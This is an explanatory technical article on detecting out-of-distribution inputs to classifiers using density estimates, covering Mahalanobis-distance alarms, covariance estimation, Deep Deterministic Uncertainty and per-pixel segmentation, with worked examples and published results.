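# Using density estimates to detect when a learned classifier operates outside its validation distribution

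## The problem: knowing when a classifier has left its validation data

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A learned classifier, such as a neural network, gets its rule from labelled examples, and its developers measure its accuracy by counting its errors on further labelled examples. This test measures accuracy only on inputs like those it contains, but the classifier may later receive inputs of another kind. Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify such inputs as they arrive. One of the oldest methods is to fit a probability density to known data. The density is high where the data are concentrated and low where they are sparse, so the method raises an alarm when a new input falls in a region of low density.

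### A segmentation network and a second scanner

Segmentation means outlining structures in an image, such as the hippocampus in a brain scan. A network does this by assigning a class to every pixel, or to every voxel of a three-dimensional scan, so *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) treats segmentation as pixel-level classification. The Dice score, a common measure of segmentation quality, is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the network marks 100 pixels, an expert marks 80, and 72 pixels are common to both, the Dice score is (2 × 72)/(100 + 80), or 0.8. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

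Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, trained a network to assign fifteen labels in brain scans from one site, Caltech. They used 11 Caltech patients for training, 5 for validation and 21 for testing, and used scans from Stanford as out-of-distribution inputs. The mean Dice score over the 21 test patients estimates how well the network would do on other Caltech patients, because the 21 are a sample of that population. Patients scanned at Stanford are not part of that population, so the Caltech results are compatible with the network doing as well on them or much worse.

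A classifier can perform much worse on data unlike its validation data. For example, an MRI scanner can produce T1-weighted and T2-weighted images, which show the same tissues with different brightness. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, a network trained on T1-weighted images segmented a T1-weighted test image well but did badly on the T2-weighted image of the same patient, even though the anatomy was identical.

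An obvious safeguard would be the network's own confidence, the probability it attaches to the class it picks. That probability can stay high on foreign inputs. One reason, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) give in *Outside the Box*, is that nobody trains ordinary networks to lower their confidence on novel inputs. Another reason lies in the arithmetic. For a problem with two classes, Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, expand the probability of class 1 given an input *x* by Bayes' rule:

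$$p(1\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid 1)\,p(1)}{p(x\mid 1)\,p(1)+p(x\mid 0)\,p(0)}$$

The term *p*(*x*|1) is the class-conditional density, the density of the inputs that belong to class 1, and *p*(1) is that class's share of the population. The result depends only on the ratio between the two classes' products of density and share. For example, suppose two equally common classes have inputs that are single numbers, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around 0 and around 2. At *x* = 10 both densities are tiny, roughly 10⁻²² for the class around 0 and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the class around 2. Yet the formula gives the class around 2 a probability above 0.9999999, because its density is much larger than the other. The ratio doesn't show that both densities are tiny, which was the only sign that *x* = 10 resembles neither class. This can lead to what Hong and colleagues call a silent failure, a wrong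 output that raises no alarm.

### Distributions, shifts and densities

A classifier's validation distribution is the population of inputs, including their sources and conditions, on which its developers measured its performance. Safety engineers use a related notion, the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions for which they make safety claims about a system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that these claims apply only within that domain, so someone must find out when the system leaves it.

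An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the reference population and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Which differences matter depends on the task. Hong and colleagues discuss the example of a picture of a familiar object in front of a novel background, which a scene classifier should treat as OOD but an object classifier should not.

Covariate shift is a change in the density of inputs, *p*(*x*), while the probability of a label given the input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. A change of scanner is usually covariate shift too. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training, such as a type of lesion that the network has no label for. Near-OOD inputs resemble the reference data, and far-OOD inputs plainly do not. For the Caltech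 network, a T1-weighted Stanford scan is near-OOD and a chest X-ray is far-OOD. Hong and colleagues warn that some papers instead use "near OOD" and "far OOD" as names for particular kinds of shift.

A density model takes a list of numbers as input. These could be pixel values, but an image has thousands or millions of them, and density estimates get less accurate as the list grows. Many methods therefore use a feature vector, the list of internal activations that the network computes for an input at a chosen layer. Erdil and colleagues average each channel of a layer over the whole image, so a layer with 64 channels yields 64 numbers. The density, or likelihood, of an input is the value that the fitted model assigns at the point defined by its list of numbers. This value is not a probability, but multiplying it by the size of a small region around the point gives approximately the probability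 that an input falls in that region.

One way to monitor a classifier is with a density alarm. Another is with a learned monitor, a second classifier trained to flag bad inputs, outputs or behaviour of another system. Its developers will also have measured its accuracy on some population, so it too can operate outside its validation distribution.

A density alarm involves up to three datasets. The classifier learns its weights from the training data. Its performance is measured on the validation data, which many papers call the test set. The density is fitted to the reference data. Hodge and colleagues keep training and validation data apart so that the verification is independent. Builders of density alarms often reuse the training data as reference data, as Erdil and colleagues did with a random subset of their training images.

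Fitting the density to the training data can cause both false alarms and missed warnings. Suppose a network is trained on scans from hospitals A and B and tested at hospital C. A density fitted to A and B may flag scans from C, even though C is the only place where the network's accuracy is known. Or suppose the training data include children but the test data contain only adults. The density will then accept a child's scan, although nobody has measured how the network performs on children.

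### Bishop's argument from low density

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop (1994) wrote that one obstacle to the industrial use of neural networks was the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would continue to give reliable outputs in routine use. He identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors. He described a quantitative way to assess novelty and studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output.

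His application was monitoring pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks*, which describes a way to measure such flows with gamma rays, attributes much of the difficulty of measuring them to the wide variety of configurations the three substances can take inside the pipe. A network may well encounter a configuration that is missing from its training data.

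Later papers agree that Bishop modelled the density of the network's inputs but disagree on the details. According to Erdil and colleagues, his inputs had 12 dimensions and he used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every known data point and adds the bumps up. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that he used 16-dimensional feature vectors, fitted the model to four classes, and successfully detected data from a fifth. They describe the decision rule as a one-sided threshold that rejects an input if its log-likelihood is too low. In both accounts the inputs had far fewer dimensions than a modern image, and Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the early success may have depended on the low dimension or on luck.

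The reason for expecting low density to matter can be read off a formula in another of Bishop's reports from the same period, *Mixture Density Networks* (1994). Suppose a network with output *f*(*x*) learns by minimising squared error. With unlimited data, the error it minimises is

$$E=\tfrac12\int\big[f(x)-\langle t\mid x\rangle\big]^2\,p(x)\,dx+\text{a term that does not depend on the network}$$

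where ⟨*t*|*x*⟩ is the average correct answer for inputs equal to *x*. The squared bracket measures how far the network is from that ideal answer, and *p*(*x*) weights the misfit. Where *p*(*x*) is close to zero, a large misfit adds almost nothing to the error, so training hardly constrains the network there.

Testing can also miss errors in regions where validation data are rare. Suppose a region of input space holds 0.1% of the validation distribution. A test set of 1,000 cases will contain about one input from it, and a network that is wrong on every input in the region will lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. If most images from a new scanner fall in that region, the network will be wrong on most of them, even though its test score correctly measured its accuracy on the validation distribution. An estimate of *p*(*x*) shows which inputs lie in such regions. Bishop notes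 in his textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) that a fitted density can also attach error bars to a network's outputs according to the novelty of the input.

Others were considering this idea around the same time. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, paired an input density model with a classifier for fault monitoring, to handle fault classes missing from the training data.

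The argument shows only that there is little evidence about the network's accuracy at points of low density. The network may still classify such points correctly, if the rule it learned happens to hold there.

### Three questions that one score has to answer

People use a density score to try to answer at least three questions about an input: whether it comes from another distribution, whether it is rare, and whether the classifier will be wrong on it.

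A traffic-sign detector from Hodge and colleagues, built for vehicles on the European market, illustrates the difference between inputs that are outside the operational design domain, unlike the training data, or misclassified. A Chinese sign is outside the domain and unlike the training data, and the detector will probably misread it. A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in only a few training images, so the detector may or may not have learned it. The detector can also misread a common European sign that it failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. A density fitted to the training images would be expected to flag the Chinese sign and the rare one, but not the common sign that the detector misreads.

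A classifier can also make errors on familiar inputs when nothing went wrong in training. Hong and colleagues observe that a prediction can be uncertain because classes overlap, as when two tissues look alike at their border. Such an input may lie where the data is dense. *Into the Unknown* (2020), a paper on monitoring networks while they run, accordingly lists failure prediction (finding misclassified inputs of known classes) separately from detecting novel classes.

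The opposite mismatch is an unusual input that the classifier handles correctly. Bishop's textbook discusses a target that depends on one input variable but not on a second. A model of the input density cannot distinguish the relevant variable from the irrelevant one because it does not use the target values. It would therefore assign a low density to an input with an ordinary value of the relevant variable and an extreme value of the irrelevant one, even though a network that had learned to ignore the irrelevant variable would still produce the correct output.

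Density can still be a guide to error. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) derives a bound on a network's training error, smoothed over neighbouring regions of its input space. The bound rises as the density of training samples falls. Such a bound gives reason to expect more errors, across many inputs, where training samples are sparse, but it cannot show whether the network is wrong on a particular scan.

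In some applications, the goal is to find unusual inputs. Jordan and Bishop describe a density model of normal mammograms that assigns low values to unusual regions of an image, which an experienced clinician then examines. This use involves no separate classifier whose accuracy is in doubt, so Hong and colleagues exclude pathology detection from their survey of OOD detection.

### Measuring how well an alarm works

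Researchers evaluate an alarm by scoring a set of labelled inputs, and what the result shows depends on the labels. If the labels record whether each scan came from Caltech or Stanford, a good result means that the score differs between the two sites. To learn whether the score predicts errors, researchers must label each scan by how well the network segmented it.

The most common summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. For example, 20 ID scans and 5 OOD scans form 100 ID-OOD pairs. Suppose three OOD scans score above all 20 ID scans, one scores above 14, and one scores above 6. The OOD scan then has the higher score in 60 + 14 + 6 = 80 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80.

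An alarm in use needs a threshold. The miss rate at 95% acceptance measures performance at one threshold, as the share of OOD inputs the alarm accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the example, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 ID scans. Three OOD scans score above it and the alarm accepts the other two, so the miss rate is 40%. If each of the five OOD scans instead scored above exactly 16 ID scans, the AUROC would still be 80/100, but the alarm would accept all five and the miss rate would be 100%.

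Many papers call the miss rate FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The name is ambiguous because papers differ on which class is positive. Erdil and colleagues, for instance, label ID images as positive when they train the last stage of their detector. If ID is the positive class, a false positive is an OOD input that the alarm accepts, and FPR95 is the miss rate. If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the alarm rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Swapping the labels and reversing the direction of the score leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 a great deal. Catching 95% of five OOD scans means catching all five, which requires rejecting 14 of the 20 ID scans (70%) in the original example but only 4 (20%) in the altered one. The original alarm therefore has the better FPR95 when ID is positive, at 40% against 100%, but the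 worse one when OOD is positive, at 70% against 20%.

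## How class-conditional Gaussian densities are fitted and turned into an alarm

A class-conditional density alarm fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped density, to the feature vectors of each class and flags an input as unfamiliar when its feature vector lies far from all of these Gaussians. Without changing the trained network, developers choose one of its layers, compute feature vectors for the reference data, estimate means and covariances, score new inputs, and compare each score with a threshold.

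### From a layer to a threshold

The Gaussians are usually fitted to activations from the penultimate layer, which the network's final layer uses to score the classes. *MahaVar* (2026), a refinement of the method, still uses features from this layer. In a segmentation network, each pixel has its own feature vector, so the same steps can be applied pixel by pixel.

The developers then run the reference data through the network and group the feature vectors by class, usually using human labels. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) instead groups objects by the class the detector predicted, so the detector's mistakes affect the class statistics.

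Let *z* be a feature vector of *d* numbers, and let class *c* have *n_c* of the *n* reference examples. The class means and the shared covariance matrix are

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature around its class mean, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. Σ pools the deviations from all classes, so the model assumes that every class has the same spread and orientation.

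The Mahalanobis distance from *z* to the mean of class *c* is

$$D_c(z)=(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

*D_c*(*z*) is the squared distance from *z* to the mean of class *c*. If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that varies little. The score of an input is the smallest *D_c*(*z*), its squared distance to the nearest class mean.

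The distance comes from the logarithm of the Gaussian density:

$$\log p(z\mid c)=-\tfrac12 D_c(z)-\tfrac12\log|\Sigma|-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$$

The determinant |Σ| measures how large a volume the class spreads over. If all classes share a covariance, the last two terms are the same for every class and every input. Dropping them does not change how inputs are ranked, so the smallest distance can replace the highest class-conditional density.

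The determinant must be kept in the density when each class has its own covariance Σ_c, estimated from that class's examples alone. For example, a single feature might have standard deviation 1 in a narrow class centred on 0, and standard deviation 10 in a wide class centred on 100. An input at 2 has squared Mahalanobis distance 4 from the narrow class and density 0.054 under it. An input at 110 has squared distance only 1 from the wide class, but its density there is 0.024, because the wide class spreads its probability over a larger range. Ranking by distance would therefore treat the second input as more familiar, even though its density is lower.

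A third score is the marginal density, which adds up the classes in proportion to their shares π_c of the population:

$$p(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,p(z\mid c)$$

This is a Gaussian mixture model with one component per class. Even when all classes have the same covariance, its density depends on the class shares and on the distance to every class, not just the nearest.

Software can compute a different score from the one it documents. The documentation in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, from the Python OOD detection library pytorch-ood, defines the score as the negative log-likelihood under the full mixture, with one covariance per class. The code omits the determinants and class shares and returns the smallest Mahalanobis distance divided by *d*. According to a comment in the code, this preserves the ranking because the omitted terms are constant per class. But those terms differ between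 classes, so omitting them can change the ranking, as it did with the narrow and wide classes.

The last step is to set the threshold. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (Hjort, 1986) derives one for a system that read symbols on maps and occasionally received objects belonging to no known class. The test compares how well the best-fitting class fits the input with how well a Gaussian of the same covariance could fit it if centred anywhere. This simplifies to rejecting an input if its distances to all the class means are at least *b*. If the features really are Gaussian and the estimates are accurate, an input's distance to its own class mean follows a chi-square distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. Setting *b* at this distribution's 95th percentile therefore causes false alarms on at most 5% of legitimate inputs.

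### An example with two classes

Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, have means (0, 0) and (6, 0). They share a covariance with variance 4 in the first feature, variance 0.25 in the second and no correlation. In two dimensions, the 5% threshold is 5.99.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Probability of A | Marginal density | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0.989 | 0.080 | no |
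| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.052 | no |
| (−3, 0) | 2.25 | 20.25 | 0.9999 | 0.026 | no |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | 0.989 | 0.00003 | yes |

The point (3, 0) lies halfway between the classes. Its Mahalanobis distance to each mean is 3²/4 = 2.25, so the alarm does not flag it, even though both classes are equally likely there and any classifier will be wrong on half of such inputs. The point (0, 2) is closer to a mean in ordinary distance, at 2 units instead of 3, but it deviates in the feature that hardly varies. Its Mahalanobis distance is therefore 2²/0.25 = 16, and the alarm flags it.

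The classifier built from these two Gaussians gives (0, 2) the same class probabilities as (0, 0), the centre of class A. The second feature has the same mean and variance in both classes, so it carries no information about the class. An extreme value of this feature sets off the alarm but leaves the predicted class unchanged, as with the irrelevant variable in Bishop's textbook.

The marginal density is also twice as high at the ambiguous midpoint (3, 0) as at (−3, 0), which is equally far from A and almost certainly belongs to it. Both classes contribute density at the midpoint, so class overlap makes an input look more familiar.

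Whether (0, 2) raises an alarm depends on the Gaussian assumption. Hjort also gives a threshold, the number of features *d* divided by the permitted false alarm rate, that holds for any distribution with the given means and covariances. With two features and a 5% rate, this threshold is 40, and (0, 2) would not raise an alarm.

### What a softmax classifier implies about its features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the shared-covariance model to trained neural networks. They justified it by a link between two kinds of classifier. A softmax classifier, the standard final layer of a network, computes

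$$P(y=c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)}$$

where training sets the weights *w_c* and offsets *b_c*. Gaussian discriminant analysis takes another route to class probabilities. It fits a Gaussian to each class and applies Bayes' rule. When the classes share a covariance, the term *z*ᵀΣ⁻¹*z* appears in every class's density and cancels. What remains has exactly the softmax form, with

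$$w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c$$

In the two-class example, the class shares are equal, so we leave them out. Class A then has zero weights and a zero offset, while class B has weights (1.5, 0) and an offset of −4.5. The two scores are equal where the first feature is 3.

So Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained softmax network "might" follow such Gaussians. But a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian classes, because it fixes only the ratios between the classes' densities. Suppose the second feature in the example clustered around 2 and −2 in both classes, independently of the first. The same softmax classifier would still be the best one, yet (0, 2) would now be among the most ordinary inputs. An alarm depends on the cancelled term, which the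 classifier's weights don't determine.

As experimental support, Lee and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the accuracy of the softmax layer. This shows that the fitted means and covariance separate the classes well, but it is weak evidence about the density far from all the means, where an alarm has to work.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) call the assumption that classes share a covariance implausible in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* A softmax layer compares classes by inner products, which depend largely on direction, so the features tend to spread outwards from the origin in rays. When they trained a network with only two final features on handwritten digits, the fitted ellipses visibly failed to match the classes.

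The method nevertheless worked well in Lee and colleagues' tests. One test used a ResNet (a common image network) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with house-number images from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs. The plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939 and a miss rate of 45% at 95% acceptance, compared with 0.899 and 68% for the network's highest softmax probability. ODIN, a rival method that rescales the softmax output and slightly perturbs the input, had a miss rate of only 13%.

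Two additions brought the Mahalanobis miss rate down to 4%. The first shifts each input's pixels slightly to reduce its distance to the nearest class, which widened the gap between ID and OOD scores in these experiments. The second takes a weighted sum of distances computed at several layers. Features from lower layers often separated the datasets better than those from the final layer.

Both additions have settings to tune. For their headline results, Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested on. A developer who doesn't know what the shift will be has no such images. When they tuned on adversarial examples instead (ID images altered to fool the network), the miss rate on SVHN rose from 4% to 24%. For a ResNet trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, it rose from 8% to 58%.

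Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for the source of the method's success by splitting the distance into principal components. These are uncorrelated directions of variation, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. If *y_i* is the input's deviation along component *i* and λ_i is the variance there, then

$$D(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives the largest weights to directions with small variance, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out. For a ResNet with 512 features trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier using only the first 9 components was as accurate as one using all of them, at 94.1%, while one using components 10 to 512 was 20.5% accurate. But components 10 to 512 were better at detecting SVHN images, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the first 9, and were slightly better than the full distance.

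The real network thus resembled the two-class example, with most of the alarm's signal in directions that hardly affect the predicted class. A single Gaussian fitted to all the features, ignoring class, also did as well as the class-conditional model, at 0.939. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under this kind of single Gaussian from the distance to each class.

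### When there are too few examples for the covariance

The directions with the least variance are also the hardest to estimate. A covariance matrix computed from *n* points has rank at most *n* − 1, so with fewer points than features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and the matrix has no inverse. Fitting a separate covariance to each class makes this more likely, because each estimate uses fewer points. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in total but only 500 per class, so a class's covariance over 512 features is always singular.

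Two common repairs treat the empty directions in opposite ways, so the same input can look ordinary under one and extremely unusual under the other. *Igeood* (2022) describes Lee and colleagues' method as using a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions with some variance. A deviation in an empty direction, however large, then adds nothing to the distance. The pytorch-ood code instead adds 0.000001 to every variance, so a deviation of just 0.01 in an empty direction adds 0.01²/0.000001 = 100.

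Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much a poor covariance estimate harms OOD detection in a classifier of voice-assistant requests (*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*). The OOD inputs were requests of a kind that none of the classes covered. They trained the network on five examples per class, 60 in all, with feature vectors of 768 numbers. With the same network, the AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples and 0.99 when they estimated it from about 30,000. The features therefore already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, and the poor covariance estimate caused the lower AUROC.

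Since nobody would have the 30,000 points in that situation, Talur and colleagues tried shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\bar\lambda\, I$$

Here λ̄ is the average variance over all directions, and *I* is the identity matrix. Shrinkage moves every variance a fraction α of the way towards the average, so none remains at zero. With α = 0.1 the AUROC rose to 0.94, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The Ledoit-Wolf estimator, which calculates α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance, did equally well. On another dataset, with 1,500 reference points, shrinkage made no difference.

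Shrinkage can also make the alarm less sensitive. In the two-class example, α = 0.1 raises the variance of the second feature from 0.25 to 0.44, and the distance of (0, 2) falls from 16 to 9.1. The alarm still flags the point, but by a smaller margin. Shrinkage reduces the influence of small-variance directions, where estimation error is worst but where Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the signal. Ledoit-Wolf chooses α to make the covariance estimate accurate, and that value may not be the best one for detection.

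Another remedy is to use principal component analysis to keep only the components with the largest variance, then fit the Gaussian to those. This guarantees an invertible covariance if there are enough examples for the components kept, but it can also discard information that helps detect unfamiliar inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi's AUROC would have fallen from 0.939 to 0.881 if they had kept only the nine components that their classifier needed.

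An invertible covariance estimate can still be too unstable to use. If the mean and covariance are estimated from 1,000 points drawn from a single 500-dimensional Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distances of those points average exactly 500. New points from the same Gaussian average about 1,005, because the estimates also fit random variation in the original sample. A threshold that accepts 95% of the original points would then reject nearly every new one, even though the distribution has not shifted. Developers can avoid this by setting the threshold on ID data that they did not use to fit the density.

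### Several Gaussians per class

One Gaussian is a poor description of a class whose features form separate clusters. If half the examples of a class lie around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), a single fitted Gaussian peaks at (0, 0), where there may be no data. A mixture with several components can represent both clusters:

$$p(z\mid c)=\sum_{j} v_{cj}\,\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_{cj},\Sigma_{cj})$$

The symbol 𝒩 stands for a Gaussian density, and the weights *v_cj* of a class sum to 1. The class labels don't reveal which example belongs to which component, so the means and covariances can't be computed directly. The expectation-maximisation algorithm finds them by alternating two steps from an initial guess:

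1. For each example, compute the probability that each component produced it, under the current parameters. For two equally weighted components with variance 1 at 0 and 4, an example at 1 belongs to the first with probability 0.98 and to the second with probability 0.02.
2. Recompute each component's weight, mean and covariance, counting every example in proportion to these probabilities.

Each round raises the likelihood of the reference data or leaves it unchanged, and the algorithm stops when the gain becomes negligible. The result depends on the starting point, so developers often run the algorithm several times and keep the best fit. They also need to choose the number of components. The variances must be kept away from zero, because otherwise a component can shrink around a single example, which makes the likelihood grow without limit even though the component describes only that example.

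With one Gaussian component per class, the labels already assign every example to its component, so fitting does not need to alternate between assigning examples and estimating parameters. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that a single pass through the training data is then enough.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

A more flexible density can't help if the network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features. This loss of distinctions between inputs is called feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates it with a network trained only on dogs and cats. Training doesn't reward the network for separating mice from cats. If a mouse gets the same features as a cat, no density fitted to those features will flag it.

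Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, tries to prevent this during training. It aims for a network *f* whose features preserve distances between inputs, within limits:

$$K_L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert\le K_U\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features. DDU aims for both with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input *x* to its output *g*(*x*), giving *x* + *g*(*x*). Spectral normalisation limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector by rescaling the matrix according to its largest singular value. If *g* stretches differences by at most a factor *L* below 1, two inputs are still at least (1 − *L*) times as far apart after the layer as before it, which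 is at least half as far when *L* = 0.5.

In practice this is an encouragement rather than a guarantee, so the case for DDU depends on experiments. In one of their experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues allowed a factor of 3, at which the inequality guarantees nothing. A network that reduces thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features must also lose some differences between inputs.

After training, DDU fits one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, and uses the marginal density *p*(*z*) to measure unfamiliarity. It measures ambiguity by the entropy of the softmax probabilities, −Σ *p_c* log *p_c*, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. If the density is low, DDU marks the input as OOD and disregards the entropy. If the density is high, it uses the entropy to determine whether the input is clear or ambiguous. In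 the two-class example, (3, 0) has an acceptable density and the maximum entropy of 0.69, so DDU would classify it as familiar but ambiguous. The point (0, 2) has an entropy of only 0.06, but DDU would classify it as unfamiliar because its density is low.

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that one model can't generally give both the best feature density and the best class probabilities, so DDU keeps the softmax layer alongside the Gaussian mixture. They tested this combination on a mix of clear and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but varied widely on clothing. With a spectrally normalised ResNet, the density separated digits from clothing. With two older architectures that lack residual connections, the densities of digits and clothing overlapped.

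On photographs, the 2021 results put DDU about level with a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged, at the running cost of one network. For a large ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| OOD dataset | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.909 |

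The ensemble column gives the better of two ensemble scores. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Mukhoti and colleagues used no OOD images for tuning. The gains were smaller on the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 than on the images of house numbers. On a harder test using a network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, DDU scored 0.594 and softmax entropy scored 0.507. DDU's score is better than chance, but of little use as an alarm.

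DDU's advantage also depended on the dataset in a later benchmark of uncertainty methods, part of the software library *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026). On near-OOD inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, DDU had an AUROC of 0.899, against 0.872 for the unmodified network. With ImageNet as the reference data, DDU was slightly ahead on far-OOD inputs (0.798 against 0.779) but well behind on near-OOD inputs (0.681 against 0.777).

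Retraining is also a burden when a network is already in use. Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid it by fitting the density at an earlier layer of the existing network, where collapse has not yet happened. At each layer they divide the variance within classes by the total variance and treat a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one where assigning each input to the nearest class mean is most accurate. In their experiments, this performed as well as or better than methods that require retraining, including on an architecture without residual connections.

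## Class-conditional densities for each pixel in segmentation networks

Because a segmentation network computes a feature vector for every pixel, a density alarm can show which parts of an image are unfamiliar. Developers fit the Gaussians much as before, but they have to account for correlated pixels and classes of very unequal size. They also need a way to combine the pixel results into one decision about the whole image.

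### What changes when every pixel has a class

An image from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving scenes, has 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, or about two million. Neighbouring pixels have similar features because the network computes them from overlapping parts of the image. A thousand pixels from one bus therefore give little information about how buses differ. If buses appear in only 12 images, they may cover millions of pixels, but estimating the variation between buses is still about as hard as it would be from 12 vectors. Developers reduce the redundancy by sampling a limited number of pixels per class in each image.

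This sampling also stops large classes, such as road, from dominating small ones during fitting. The imbalance returns if the alarm uses the marginal density, which weights each class by its share of the pixels. Suppose road covers 40% of pixels and bicycles cover 0.1%, and the two classes have the same covariance and lie far apart. The log-density is then lower at the centre of the bicycle class than at the centre of the road class by log 400, or about 6. A typical bicycle pixel therefore scores about the same as a road pixel at a squared Mahalanobis distance of 12 from the road centre. Scoring each pixel by its highest class-conditional density removes this penalty, which is an improvement if the alarm should flag only inputs that fit none of the classes, but not if it should also flag rare ones.

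Someone who must accept or reject a whole scan needs a single score for it. Averaging over all pixels can hide a small anomaly. If 1% of pixels score ten times as high as usual, the average rises by only 9%. Raising an alarm whenever any pixel exceeds a threshold can instead cause too many false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% per pixel, a normal Cityscapes image would contain about 20,000 flagged pixels. Developers therefore need to set the threshold using scores of whole ID images, however they combine the pixel scores.

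### One Gaussian per class, shared by all positions

Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) extended DDU to pixels in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*. They first examined whether each position in the image needs its own Gaussians. The means of the same class at pairs of distant positions were much closer together than the means of different classes. They therefore fitted one mean and one covariance per class for all positions, which saves a great deal of memory. They then computed the marginal density and softmax entropy for each pixel.

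They also treated pixels as independent samples. Their comparison of means supports sharing the Gaussians across positions, but it doesn't show whether neighbouring pixels are independent. With shared Gaussians, the density no longer depends directly on position, so an organ in the wrong place can get an ordinary density if its features look typical of that organ.

The test used Pascal VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs, and the common segmentation network DeepLabv3+. The baselines were softmax entropy, an ensemble of three networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. Mukhoti and colleagues varied the threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" pixels, and measured how often pixels marked certain were classified correctly and how often misclassified pixels were marked uncertain. DDU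 did best at most thresholds. It took 0.26 seconds per image, compared with 0.88 for the ensemble and 1.58 for dropout.

These results concern errors on familiar kinds of photograph. The study included no OOD dataset and reported no OOD detection figures.

### Mixtures conditioned on the network's output

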